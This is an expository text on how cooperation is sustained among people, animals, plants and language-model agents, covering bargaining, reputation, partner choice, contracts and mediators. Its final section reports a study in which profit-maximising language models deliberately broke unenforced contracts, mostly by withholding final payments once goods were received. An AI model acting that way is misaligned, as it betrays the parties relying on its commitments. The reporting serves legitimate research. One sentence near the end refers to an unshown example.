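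Alternatively, a group can require each newcomer to do one favour before receiving any. Suppose everyone can see all records. An established agent that refuses a favour and changes its name gains 1 now, but gets −1 instead of 2 in the next round. Doing the favour and keeping its name is at least as good if 3δ ≥ 1, which is again the condition δ ≥ 1/3. Honest newcomers must also do the initial favour, because the group cannot tell them apart from returning cheats.

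### Repetition and rivalry between teams of language models

Some researchers think repeated meetings and reputation are not enough to explain human cooperation, and that competition between groups also played a part. According to the theory of *super-additive cooperation*, neither repetition nor group competition reliably sustains cooperation alone, but the two together do. Tonini and Galke (2025) tested this idea in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* with three small open models (Qwen3 14B, Phi-4 reasoning and Cogito 14B).

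Six copies of one model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each player scored 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both refused. If only one refused, it scored 5 and the other scored 0. The prompt used neutral labels for the two choices. Every five rounds, each agent drafted a plan, criticised it and revised it. Agents could end a match early, and they did not know who their opponent was during the first round of a match.

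Tonini and Galke ran three kinds of tournament, each five times per model. In the individual tournament, every agent played every other agent and tried to get the highest personal score. In the rivals-only tournament, two teams of three played only against each other, and agents tried to get the highest team score. In the combined tournament, agents on the same teams played both teammates and rivals, and tried to do well on both scores.

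| Model and measure | Individual | Rivals only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, all rounds | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Qwen3, first rounds | 27% | 26% | 39% |
| Phi-4, all rounds | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Phi-4, first rounds | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Cogito, all rounds | 50% | 59% | 55% |
| Cogito, first rounds | 61% | 71% | 65% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined tournament, as the theory predicts, mainly because they cooperated more with teammates. Cogito cooperated most in the rivals-only tournament and treated teammates and rivals about the same. It also did worst on questions about the game, so its cooperation may partly reflect confusion.

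The results for Qwen3 and Phi-4 have a simpler explanation than super-additive cooperation. An agent that wants a high team score values its teammates' points as well as its own. Cooperating with a teammate raises the pair's joint score from 5 to 6 if the teammate cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the teammate defects, so cooperation helps the team even in a single round. In the rivals-only tournament, agents had the same reason to value their teammates' points but never played a teammate, so they couldn't raise the team score this way.

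The increase in first-round cooperation is more surprising, because agents did not yet know whether they were facing a teammate. But two of each agent's five opponents in the combined tournament were teammates, which gave it some reason to cooperate with an opponent it could not yet identify. The first-round estimates are also imprecise, and the 95 percent confidence intervals for the individual and combined tournaments overlap for both models.

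The design doesn't isolate repetition either, since matches in all three tournaments could last several rounds. A clearer test would give agents the same goal throughout and compare single rounds with repeated ones, with and without a rival team.

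## Choosing partners, leaving them and bargaining with them

In a repeated favour game between two agents, A can respond to B's refusal only by refusing in turn. In practice, A can often also leave and look for another partner. How much A would gain by leaving depends on who else is available, and it affects how well B treats A and how the two divide what they gain together.

### Power as the other agent's dependence

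The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, proposed that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A:

*P*(A over B) = *D*(B on A)

He defined agent A's power over agent B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. B's dependence on A increases with how much B wants what A can provide and decreases with how easily B can get it elsewhere. Dependence here is a matter of degree, whereas in dependence theory as Sichman and Demazeau use it, B's dependence is either present or absent.

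Emerson illustrates the idea with two children, A and B, who are each other's only playmates and equally keen to play. They take turns choosing games until a third child, C, moves into the neighbourhood and meets A but not B. B hasn't changed, but A now needs B less, and Emerson expects A gradually to start dominating B. He therefore describes power as a property of a relationship. A has gained power over B but would have none over a child with a dozen other friends.

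Two agents with equal power over each other may each have a lot of it or very little. Two firms that would both fail without each other can demand a lot from each other, while two occasional trading partners can demand very little.

### Dividing a gain of 10

Emerson left open exactly how wants and alternatives combine. Bargaining theory gives one answer for cases in which agents divide a known amount. Suppose A and B can gain 10 by working together but get nothing from each other unless they agree on how to share it. An agent's *outside option* is what it can get without this partner. If the outside options are *d*(A) and *d*(B), the *Nash bargaining solution* is the division that maximises

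[*x*(A) − *d*(A)] × [*x*(B) − *d*(B)], where *x*(A) + *x*(B) = 10

Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Each agent therefore gets its outside option plus half of what remains:

*x*(B) = *d*(B) + [10 − *d*(A) − *d*(B)]/2

Suppose A and B are dividing 10. If neither has an outside option, each gets 5. If B can get 4 elsewhere, they split the remaining 6 equally, so B gets 4 + 3 = 7 and A gets 3. This fits Emerson's principle. At an even split, B would lose only 1 if the talks failed, while A would lose 5. At 7 and 3, each would lose 3, so they depend equally on the agreement.

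But if B would not give up 5 to get 4, A can ignore the threat. B's outside option then matters only when it is worth more than an even split, in which case A has to match it but need not offer more.

| B can get elsewhere | Nash solution (A, B) | If A ignores empty threats (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| 4 | 3, 7 | 5, 5 |
| 6 | 2, 8 | 4, 6 |
| 8 | 1, 9 | 2, 8 |

The better prediction depends on when B receives the 4. If B earns it while the two negotiate, delay hurts A more than B, and B can hold out for 7. If B gets it only by leaving for good, the threat to leave is a bluff.

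An outside option may also depend on another bargain. Suppose four firms form a line, A–B–C–D. Any two neighbours can gain 10 together, but each firm can make only one deal. The firms gain most in total if A works with B and C works with D. B might tell A that it could go to C instead. If C is getting *x* from its deal with D, B could offer C slightly more than *x* and keep almost 10 − *x*. If we take 10 − *x* as B's outside option and work out C's in the same way, the Nash formula gives B and C 6⅔ each and A and D 3⅓ each.

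Rong and Tang (2026), in *Credible Nash Bargaining Solution for Bilateral Trading Networks*, use a stricter test. They calculate B's outside option in bargaining with A by removing the link between A and B and finding what B would get in a stable outcome of the remaining market. In this example, B and D would both want to work with C, and C could use their competition to push B's share down to nothing. B therefore can't credibly threaten to leave A, and every firm gets 5.

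### One author and two typesetters

Suppose Ana's paper is worth 10 and needs one typesetter, either Bruno or Clara. Typesetting takes no effort, and neither typesetter can earn anything without her. As in the earlier example of her €1,000 prize, Ana gets the full 10 in the core, because the typesetters would undercut each other.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the same result for one seller and two buyers. They contrast it with a market of one seller and one buyer, where competition does not determine the price. Adding a single rival therefore reduces Bruno's share, which could have been anything up to 10, to zero.

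The *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, rewards agents for what they contribute. Imagine the agents joining a group one at a time. Each agent's contribution is the amount by which the group's earnings rise when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders. If *P* is the group already present when agent *i* arrives, then

Shapley value of *i* = average of [*v*(*P* with *i*) − *v*(*P*)] over all orders

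Here the group earns 10 once it has Ana and at least one typesetter.

| Order of arrival | Who completes the team |
|---|---|
| Ana, Bruno, Clara | Bruno |
| Ana, Clara, Bruno | Clara |
| Bruno, Ana, Clara | Ana |
| Bruno, Clara, Ana | Ana |
| Clara, Ana, Bruno | Ana |
| Clara, Bruno, Ana | Ana |

Ana completes the team in four of the six orders, so her share is 2/3, or about 6.7. Bruno and Clara each get 1/6, or about 1.7. Under this rule, competition weakens the typesetters gradually. If Davi joined as a third typesetter, Ana's share would rise to 3/4 and each typesetter's would fall to 1/12.

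However, the agents have no reason to keep to these shares unless something enforces them. Ana and Bruno get about 8.3 between them, but they could drop Clara and divide 10. The Shapley value is more useful as a standard of fairness than as a prediction of the outcome of free bargaining.

Bruno and Clara can do better by refusing to negotiate separately. Ana then faces a single partner, neither side has an outside option, and the Nash solution gives her 5 and each of them 2.5. This is one of four ways Emerson thought a weaker agent could reduce a stronger one's advantage. Bruno could also lose interest in the paper, find other authors to work for, or offer Ana something else she values, such as recognition, which is often easy to give.

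### Bargaining in the laboratory

In 1978, Cook and Emerson tested whether a person's position in a network gives them power over others. According to *Social Exchange Networks* (Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, 2016), the experiment separated the value of partners from their number by giving everyone equally many trading partners. All trades were equally valuable in the balanced networks, but trades with one central person were worth more in the unbalanced ones.

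For example, suppose four people can each make only one trade, with any of the others. A trade with A is worth 10, and a trade between two of the others is worth 4. The only outcome in the core gives A 8 and everyone else 2. If A's partner asked for more than 2, at least one of the other two would be getting no more than 2 and would offer A a better deal.

In the actual experiment, differences in earnings became very small in the balanced networks but persisted in the unbalanced ones. The central people benefited from their position even though, as Cook and Emerson reported, they did not know what it was or how much power it gave them.

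However, they did not use all of this power, because they cared about fairness and became committed to particular partners, which made them slower to switch. When power was unequal, women formed stronger commitments than men. The core does not account for such restraint, because it assumes that people always take a better offer. The Shapley value does give the weaker side something, but as credit for what they could contribute. The experiment supports the core's prediction about who gains from their position, but not its prediction that they take everything they can.

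A 1983 experiment by Cook, Emerson and two colleagues hid information from participants to limit the effect of fairness. In its design, which became standard, experimenters randomly assign people to positions in a network, and pairs exchange offers on how to divide a fixed amount. If they do not agree in time, they get nothing. This bargaining can give some people power over others even if they do not understand the network. *Actors' Responses to Outcomes in Exchange Networks* examined five networks and found that people repeatedly included in trades generally demanded more, while those repeatedly excluded demanded less. The two responses differed in size and changed as people gained experience.

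Bruno and Clara's joint negotiation also resembles a 1984 laboratory experiment that Neuhofer and colleagues describe. In it, Cook and Gillmore let two weaker people combine against a stronger one. The weaker people often did so, especially when power was very unequal, and their coalition then split the profits almost evenly with the stronger person.

Exact predictions have done less well than the general principle. Cook and Yamagishi developed Emerson's idea into a theory in which bargainers settle where they depend equally on each other, as A and B do at 3 and 7. This theory came ninth of the ten that Willer and Emanuelson compared in 2008. The top-ranked theory took account of how likely each person was to be excluded and how strongly they would resist a poor offer. Willer was not a neutral judge, because he had helped to develop the research programme that produced the top-ranked theory.

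The experiments also mostly used binding agreements. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* predicted that people would use their power less when they did one another favours without first agreeing on terms, and an experiment partly supported this.

### How the possibility of leaving sustains cooperation

An agent can leave a partner who refuses to help instead of refusing in return, but leaving deters refusal only if the abandoned partner has trouble finding a new one. Suppose everyone in a large population helps new partners and leaves anyone who refuses. If new partners are available at once, an agent that always refuses gets a payoff of 3 from a different partner in every round, while two helpers who stay together get only 2 each. The freedom to leave then makes cheating more profitable. *Game theory in biology* describes this problem and two remedies from earlier models: better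 detection of cheats and a payoff penalty for switching partners.

If it takes *k* rounds to find a new partner, the refuser gets *b* once every *k* + 1 rounds. Helping pays better over a long game when

*b*/(*k* + 1) < *b* − *c*, or equivalently *k* > *c*/(*b* − *c*)

In the favour game, the search for a new partner has to take more than half a round to make refusing worse than cooperating. One round is enough, because it lowers the refuser's average to 1.5. If a favour were worth only 1.25 to the receiver, the search would have to take more than four rounds.

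An agent can also use the possibility of leaving to get better terms. A partner that returns only every second favour leaves A with an average of 0.5 per round. A may accept this if it would otherwise get 0, but not if a new partner would soon give it 2. Each agent's best alternative therefore limits how unfair a lasting exchange can be.

Biologists have applied these ideas to animals, plants and microbes. *Biological trade and markets* (Hammerstein and Noë, 2016) reviews *biological market theory*, which the pair introduced in the 1990s. The theory treats many forms of cooperation as trade between organisms that can choose among partners. No court enforces these trades, so continuing to trade must be in each organism's own interest. Hammerstein and Noë point out that leaving a partner affects it much as refusing to help it would in a repeated game. They consider the evidence for partner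 choice much stronger than the evidence that animals cooperate simply because they will meet again, although as founders of the theory they are hardly neutral.

Some of their best evidence comes from comparing organisms with and without alternatives. Cleaner wrasses eat parasites off other fish but sometimes take a bite of the fish as well. Fish that can't travel to another cleaner get worse service than those that can. In experiments with wild vervet monkeys, a low-ranking female who alone could provide food for her group received extra grooming. When the experimenters let a second female provide food too, the first received significantly less grooming.

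Better alternatives can make an individual less helpful. Among paper wasps, subordinate females gather food for a dominant female's nest. *Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps* describes an experiment in which researchers removed nests and released one wasp from each to test whether subordinates could go elsewhere. At least 24 of 32 recent arrivals and 17 of 34 established subordinates joined other nests or started new ones with others. When subordinates had more such options, they foraged less for their group. Dominant females had to compete for helpers and so accepted less help from each.

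According to *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, people generally cooperate more when they can avoid bad partners or pick good ones than when experimenters force them into pairs. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* explains that forced pairing favours strategies such as tit for tat, because an agent that cannot leave its partner has to change the partner's behaviour.

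### Soybeans that cut off their bacteria

Rhizobia are soil bacteria that live in nodules on the roots of soybeans and other legumes. They turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Supplying nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could use to multiply. A plant usually hosts several strains, and *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* points out that a strain that supplies no nitrogen can therefore live off a plant that the other strains keep healthy. The bacteria are in a public goods game, and the plant cannot reliably keep free-riders out of its roots.

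In 2003, biologists in California and Edinburgh tested whether soybeans treat such bacteria worse after the bacteria have settled. They turned ordinary rhizobia into free-riders by replacing the air around them with a mixture of argon and oxygen that contained only about 0.03 percent nitrogen. The bacteria could then supply only about 1 percent of the usual amount of nitrogen. The biologists did this to whole plants, half of a plant's roots, and single nodules, and then counted the bacteria.

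The rhizobia that could not supply nitrogen reproduced about half as successfully as the others. Within 48 hours, oxygen levels in their nodules had fallen, apparently because the plant let less in. The bacteria probably had enough nitrogen for themselves, since even 1 percent of normal production would have let them quadruple during the ten-day test on single nodules.

Biologists call this response a *sanction*. Students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment had to pay to punish free-riders, but a plant saves resources when it stops supporting an unproductive nodule. Hammerstein and Noë make a similar point about yucca plants, which drop flowers where moths have laid too many eggs. They think the plants probably first evolved to stop feeding damaged flowers, and that the effect on these moths was a by-product. If so, no plant had to make a sacrifice to punish moths for the benefit of other plants.

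Soybeans also seem to respond to partial free-riding. Kiers (2006) set nitrogen production at about 1, 17, 33, 50 and 100 percent of its potential and found that bacteria that supplied more nitrogen also reproduced more. Adding nitrate, which gives the plant nitrogen without the bacteria's help, made the sanctions more severe, as one would expect of an agent with a better outside option. But according to *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?*, nitrate shrank good and bad nodules in proportion in soybean work by Kiers and colleagues, so the plant may simply have invested less in all its bacteria.

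The same paper raises a problem with the gas method. A strain that naturally supplies little nitrogen may save energy by doing so, while bacteria deprived of nitrogen may not. The experiments could therefore underestimate how much bacteria gain from free-riding in nature.

Free-riding strains are common in some soils, although perfect sanctions would make them rare. They may escape sanctions by sharing nodules with productive strains. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* reports that mixed nodules are common in wild-growing annual lupines and that soybean nodules with intermediate nitrogen production receive only partial sanctions. *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* leaves open whether legumes actively penalise poor nodules or instead form more and larger nodules with strains they prefer from the start.

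### Plants and fungi that can both choose

Rhizobia in a nodule cannot retaliate or move to another plant. The fungi that live in and around plant roots supply phosphorus and receive carbon, mostly as sugars. They are in a stronger position than rhizobia because plants and fungi each have many partners and can drop any one of them, as Discover's *The World's Biggest Market and It's Underground* explains.

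MykoWeb's *Fair Trade Fungi* describes experiments, published in 2011 by Toby Kiers and an international team, that tested whether plants and fungi each reward the partners that give them more. The researchers grew *Medicago*, a relative of alfalfa, with one fungus that shared phosphorus readily and with others that shared less. They gave the plants carbon dioxide containing a traceable form of carbon, then measured how much of it reached each fungus's RNA. The fungus that shared more phosphorus had received more of the carbon.

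To test whether the plants simply preferred that species, however much phosphorus it supplied, the team grew roots and fungi in dishes with three compartments, where they could change what one partner had to offer. When they gave the generous fungus extra phosphorus, the roots sent it more carbon. The roots did not do the same for the less generous fungus. That fungus stored more of its phosphorus in a form the plant could not use, so the plant had gained little from the extra supply. The fungi also gave more phosphorus to roots with plenty of sugar than to roots with little.

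A model by Wyatt and colleagues, which Hammerstein and Noë discuss, shows how such a market could remain stable. Each plant and fungus divides what it gives among its partners in proportion to what it receives from each. If all do this, they end up trading at the same exchange rate. The trade lasts only if each organism has enough competitors of its own kind.

Real exchange is less orderly. In one comparison, fungi supplied blanketflower with more phosphorus per unit of carbon when the soil contained more phosphorus, but they did not do this for grasses growing with it. In another, larch seedlings suppressed one fungus whenever an alternative was present, even though all the fungi benefited them about equally, so the seedlings were clearly choosing, but not by how much they received.

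Kiers and van der Heijden (2006), in *Mutualistic Stability in the Arbuscular Mycorrhizal Symbiosis*, consider a different explanation that requires no bargaining, in which the partners exchange surplus goods. If a plant has more carbon than it can use, it loses nothing by letting a fungus have some, just as firms A and B lost nothing by swapping spare computing time for spare data. Neither partner would be tempted to cheat, because neither would be sacrificing anything. The dish experiments show that the amounts exchanged depend on what the partner supplies, but they don't show how much either side sacrifices.

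### When leaving is too easy, or impossible

Agents who can leave easily have less reason to invest in a relationship. Suppose firm A could spend 6 on software that works only with firm B's records and would earn A an extra 1 in each round. If the relationship has a 0.9 chance of continuing after each round, it lasts ten rounds on average, so the software earns 10 on average and is worth building. If better offers elsewhere lower that chance to 0.75, the software earns only 4 on average, and A does not build it. A also has to worry that B will wait until the software is finished and then demand better terms.

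A partner that is easy to replace is not worth rescuing, as Barclay's model of stakes showed. Some loyalty can therefore benefit both sides, even if it means turning down a better offer. Lawler and Yoon, in *Commitment in exchange relations*, predicted that partners would become more attached if they depended on each other heavily and equally. Three laboratory experiments supported this, as such partners tended to stay together despite attractive alternatives, gave each other small gifts and contributed to new joint ventures. Someone who stays because of attachment rather than necessity can still leave if the partner starts to exploit them.

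An agent that cannot leave has no such protection. Emerson's example is a town with only one lender, where anyone who needs a loan to build a house must accept that lender's terms. He expected borrowers in this position to be ready to accept new lenders. The same would be true of the reef fish with only one cleaner within reach.

Specialisation can remove an agent's alternatives. Bullhorn acacias feed and house ants that defend them against plant-eating animals. According to Hammerstein and Noë, the ants have lost the ability to digest sucrose (ordinary sugar) and depend on the acacia's nectar, which contains almost none. The tree no longer makes the defensive chemicals that other acacias have in their leaves. Because each needs the other to survive, neither gains much by cheating. If only the ants had specialised, the tree could have fed them less, because they could not have left for another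 food source.

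## Contracts, mediators and other binding agreements

An agent that specialises for one partner can end up worse off if it has to invest before the two agree on terms. Suppose firm A can spend 6 on forecasting software that works only with firm B's records and is worth 10 to B. If A builds the software before they agree on a price, it has no other buyer, so the two bargain over the 10 and split it equally. A receives 5 and loses 1 overall. A expects this and doesn't build the software, although building it would have produced a total gain of 4.

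Economists call this the *hold-up problem*. A has already spent the 6 and cannot use it to bargain for more, because A would rather accept 5, or even 1, than nothing.

Information can cause a similar problem. If A inspects B's weather records before paying for them, it could copy them and then decline to pay. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) studies this problem for sellers of ideas, who do best to disclose nothing. It proposes that the buyer and seller each send an AI agent into secure hardware, where the agents can examine the idea while it stays secret.

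### Terms that protect an investment

A and B could instead sign a contract before A spends anything. If B must pay 8 for working software, A and B each gain 2. Any price between 6 and 10 leaves both better off than they would be without the software.

B's payment has to depend on what A delivers. If B must pay 8 whatever it receives, A can save 6 by delivering something useless. A court may not be able to judge forecasting software, but it doesn't have to under an *option contract*, which lets B buy the software for 8 or walk away. B gains 2 by buying good software but loses 8 by buying useless software, so A gets paid only if it does the work.

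But if the firms can renegotiate, B can turn down the option and offer 5 for the finished software, and A will accept because it has no other buyer. A expects this, so it again builds nothing.

*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested such terms on language models instructed to maximise profit. A seller decided whether to adapt its equipment to one buyer. The table compares how often agents and people made this investment.

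| Terms | People | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| The contract suggests a price of $15,000 | – | 0% |
| The sale takes place automatically at $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
| The buyer may buy at $15,000, otherwise no sale | 90.9% | 100% |

The agents never invested when they could renegotiate the option, although a renegotiable option had raised investment among people. Anyone designing contracts for such agents therefore can't rely on a sense of fairness to keep the price at 8.

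### A fine for not helping

A contract can also change the favour game. Suppose A and B agree that an agent that doesn't help must pay the other 1.5. If neither helps, the two payments cancel out.

| | B helps | B does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | 2, 2 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **A does not help** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Refusing still saves A 1, but it now also loses A the fine of 1.5, whatever B does, so helping is dominant. In general, the fine must exceed *c*, the amount the helper gives up, which is 1 here. The value of the favour, *b*, determines whether the agents want the contract, since each gains *b* − *c* by signing (2 here), but it doesn't affect how large the fine must be.

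In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) used the same fine of 1.5 in a prisoner's dilemma to illustrate what they call formal contracts. They applied these contracts to programs that learn by trial and error to maximise their own rewards. One program proposes a contract that moves reward from one program to another under stated conditions, and any other program can veto it. After signing, the programs may still act as they like, but the contract changes what they earn.

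Such a contract can help even when only one side depends on the other. In a game called Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if somebody removes waste from a river. The cleaner gets no reward for this work. Christoffersen and colleagues let the agents agree that the others would give the cleaner part of their reward for each piece of waste removed. In another game, an ambulance could give part of its reward to the cars ahead for letting it through. The researchers tested five games with two, four and eight agents. Agents with contracts usually earned far more in total than agents that learned separately without them. The main exception was a game in which two agents harvested apples from a field so large that they hardly got in each other's way.

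They also proved that contracts can guarantee the highest total reward if one agent makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and can choose from a wide enough range of contracts. This holds in every *subgame perfect* equilibrium, meaning one that does not depend on threats an agent would have no reason to carry out.

The guarantee does not ensure a fair split, and in the proof the proposer takes the whole gain. In the favour game, A could offer the contract with the fine but charge B 2 for signing. Both would help, and A would end up with 4 while B got 0, the same as B would get without a contract. Christoffersen and colleagues found that letting other agents make proposals as well can lower the total, though it might seem fairer.

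### What it takes to enforce a contract

Someone has to be able to tell whether an agent helped. If an inspector catches only half of all refusals, a fine of 1.5 lowers a refuser's payoff by 0.75 on average, so refusing still pays. More generally, if the inspector catches a refusal with probability *q* and wrongly fines a helper with probability *e*, helping is better when

(*q* − *e*) × fine > 1

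With *q* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.1, the fine has to be above 2.5. If the fine goes to the other agent, that agent also has a reason to report refusals that never happened.

Christoffersen and colleagues show that an enforcer can rely on the result alone, without watching the agents work, provided the result reveals who broke the agreement. If no records arrive, the enforcer can tell that B didn't send them, but a poor forecast could be due to either B's records or A's computing.

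The enforcer must also be able to collect fines. If B has only 1.5 to lose, no fine can take more than that, so the inspector must catch more than two-thirds of refusals to deter B, even if it never wrongly accuses a firm that helped. Asking both firms for a deposit makes collection easier but excludes agents with no savings.

A contract's terms have to cover the events that occur. Suppose a flood destroys the weather records. If the contract makes no exception for accidents, B pays a fine for something it could not prevent. If the contract makes an exception, B may become careless or falsely claim a flood. Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it doesn't specify what the parties must do in every possible event. Most real contracts are incomplete because nobody can list every event in advance.

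Inspectors, deposits and lawyers also use up some of the gain from cooperation. According to *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), comparisons of ways to sustain cooperation between language models have largely ignored these expenses. In the favour game, two agents would do better without a contract if enforcing it took more than 2 from each.

### How a mediator works

A *mediator* is a third party that acts for the agents that delegate to it. In the favour game, it could announce this rule: help if both delegate, otherwise do not. The game then proceeds as follows:

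1. Both agents learn the rule.
2. Each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to help, refuse or delegate.
3. The mediator counts how many have delegated.
4. If both have, it makes both of them help. If only one has, it refuses on that agent's behalf.

| | B delegates | B helps | B refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **A helps** | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
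| **A refuses** | 0, 0 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A never does worse by delegating than by refusing. Delegating gives A 2 more if B also delegates, and the same payoff if B helps or refuses. Both agents delegating is an equilibrium, but so is both refusing, because an agent gains nothing by being the only one to delegate.

The mediator must control the agents' actions, though it doesn't need to fine anyone or move money. Surgeons have this kind of control when they operate on all the donors in a kidney exchange at once. If B could delegate and then secretly withhold its records, the rule would bind B no more than a promise would.

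A small change to the rule can make the mediator useless. If the mediator helps whenever anyone delegates, an agent that delegates alone gets −1, just as if it had helped alone, so both agents face the original favour game again. One of the sample prompts in the CoopEval study contains this kind of mediator.

### Comparing the arrangements

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared contracts and mediators with repetition and reputation. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without, which they count as six models. Each had instructions to maximise its own points. The models played every combination of opponents in four social dilemmas:

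- a prisoner's dilemma in which helping takes 1 from the giver and is worth 2 to the other player;
- a public goods game with three players and a multiplier of 1.5;
- the *traveler's dilemma*, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both receive that many points. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets it plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2;
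- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest 4 more points with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds.

In the traveler's dilemma, two players who both say 5 get 5 each. If one says 4 while the other says 5, the one who said 4 gets 6, so each wants to undercut the other until both say 2.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four arrangements can work in principle. If every player prefers an outcome *a* to one of the game's equilibria, contracts and mediators can achieve the payoffs of *a* in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Repetition, and reputation with full records, can do the same if another round is likely enough.

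The proofs all adapt grim trigger, in which everyone plays their part of *a* unless someone deviates, and then plays *s\**. A mediator plays *a* if all players delegate to it, and otherwise plays *s\** for those who did. Under a contract, each player who plays their part of *a* receives a payment from every other player, and each payment is larger than anyone could gain by deviating. If all comply, the payments cancel out. The theorem does not rule out bad equilibria, so the players may still reject the contract and refuse to cooperate.

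The models designed the contracts and mediators themselves. Each model proposed one, then voted for any proposals it approved of, and the proposal with the most votes won. A contract took effect only if every player then signed it. In the repeated games, models saw the last three rounds, and there was an 80 percent chance of another round after each one. The study tested two forms of reputation, one showing only a partner's own recent games and the other also showing the records of that partner's earlier partners.

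In the table, 0 is the payoff when nobody cooperates and 1 is the payoff when everyone does. The last column gives the average after the selection process described below.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public good | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
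| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, wider records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | – |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts had the highest average largely because of the public goods game. In the other three games, mediators did about as well, and in the trust game repetition did better than both. A mediator for three players works only if all three delegate, because two contributors get no more than they would if nobody contributed. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, which made the result worse for everyone else. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best choice but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". A good contract, once signed, makes contributing the best choice even if another player makes a mistake.

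The ranking also changed when Tewolde and colleagues added a stag hunt, in which the players only need to trust each other. In that game, the players cooperated almost fully under both forms of reputation. Contracts did worst of the four arrangements, apparently because they confused GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B.

Contracts move points between players, so results can be unequal in ways the average doesn't show. The Gemini model without reasoning scored 1.138 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude scored only 0.557, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice".

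Reputation did badly partly because the models made little use of it. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. Tewolde thinks models may find contracts and mediators easier to understand than reputation. A contract states how each action changes the payoff, whereas with reputation a model has to interpret a partner's history and guess what the partner will do.

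Tewolde also warns that the study compared particular versions of each arrangement. Contracts and mediators may have succeeded partly because of the vote, which let one good proposal make up for several bad ones. Reputation might have worked better if the models could have agreed on what counts as bad behaviour. The games are also very simple, which is why *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) uses a marketplace with several goods instead.

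### What happens when users switch to better models

People may stop using models that earn little. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with *replicator dynamics*, in which a type's share grows if it scores above average and shrinks if it scores below. All six models started with equal shares. In each of 1,000 steps, the simulation multiplied each model's share by *e* to the power of 0.1 times its score, then rescaled the shares to add up to 1.

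Suppose half the agents in a population always help in the ordinary favour game and half never do. A helper scores 1 less than a refuser, however many of each there are, so the ratio of helpers to refusers falls by about 10 percent per step. After 50 steps, fewer than 1 percent of agents are helpers. Under a contract that fines refusers 1.5, helpers score 0.5 more than refusers and make up more than 99 percent of the population after 100 steps.

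The models followed the same pattern. Without any arrangement, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, and the average fell from 0.072 to 0.021. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the average rose to almost 1. Tewolde and colleagues could not test reputation this way because each model's score in that setting depended on a changing mix of partners.

Selection can also remove models that profit from others' mistakes. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B earned the second-highest score in the original population but the second-lowest in the final one.

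These scores are near 1 because weak models became rare, not because any model learned to cooperate. The simulation changed only how common each model was. Users who cannot switch models, or who don't know how well theirs is performing, would not get the same benefit.

### Contracts in ordinary language

A contract in CoopEval is one number for each action, and the program running the game collects every payment. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case, in which language models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol) wrote their own terms and nobody enforced them. Acting as a customer and a caterer, the models negotiated prices, deliveries and payments, then carried out the contract over 11 weeks that alternated between payment and production. In some versions, ingredient prices varied, food spoiled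 and deliveries arrived incomplete.

The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15 percent of the contracts left at least one side worse off than it would have been with no deal. Most of these harmful contracts arose when supplies were very uncertain. In one such setting, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple program that made gradual concessions did better.

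The models added clauses for things going wrong, such as carrying a missed delivery over to the next week, only when the researchers prompted them to. Even then, the clauses did little to make the contracts easier to keep.

Sajja and colleagues tested whether models keep contracts by giving them 180 ready-made ones and a partner that complied as long as they did. As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90 percent of games, typically by withholding the last payment once it had all the food. As suppliers, the models broke it first in 16 to 42 percent of games, and about as often when the contract was easy to keep. An analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94 percent of customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 56 percent of suppliers'.

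John is in the same position after Carol has restarted the server. The models were told to maximise their own payoff, and paying for food they already had would have lowered it. Telling them not to be the first to break the contract, or telling them they would deal with the same partner again, sharply reduced breaches but also lowered their earnings.

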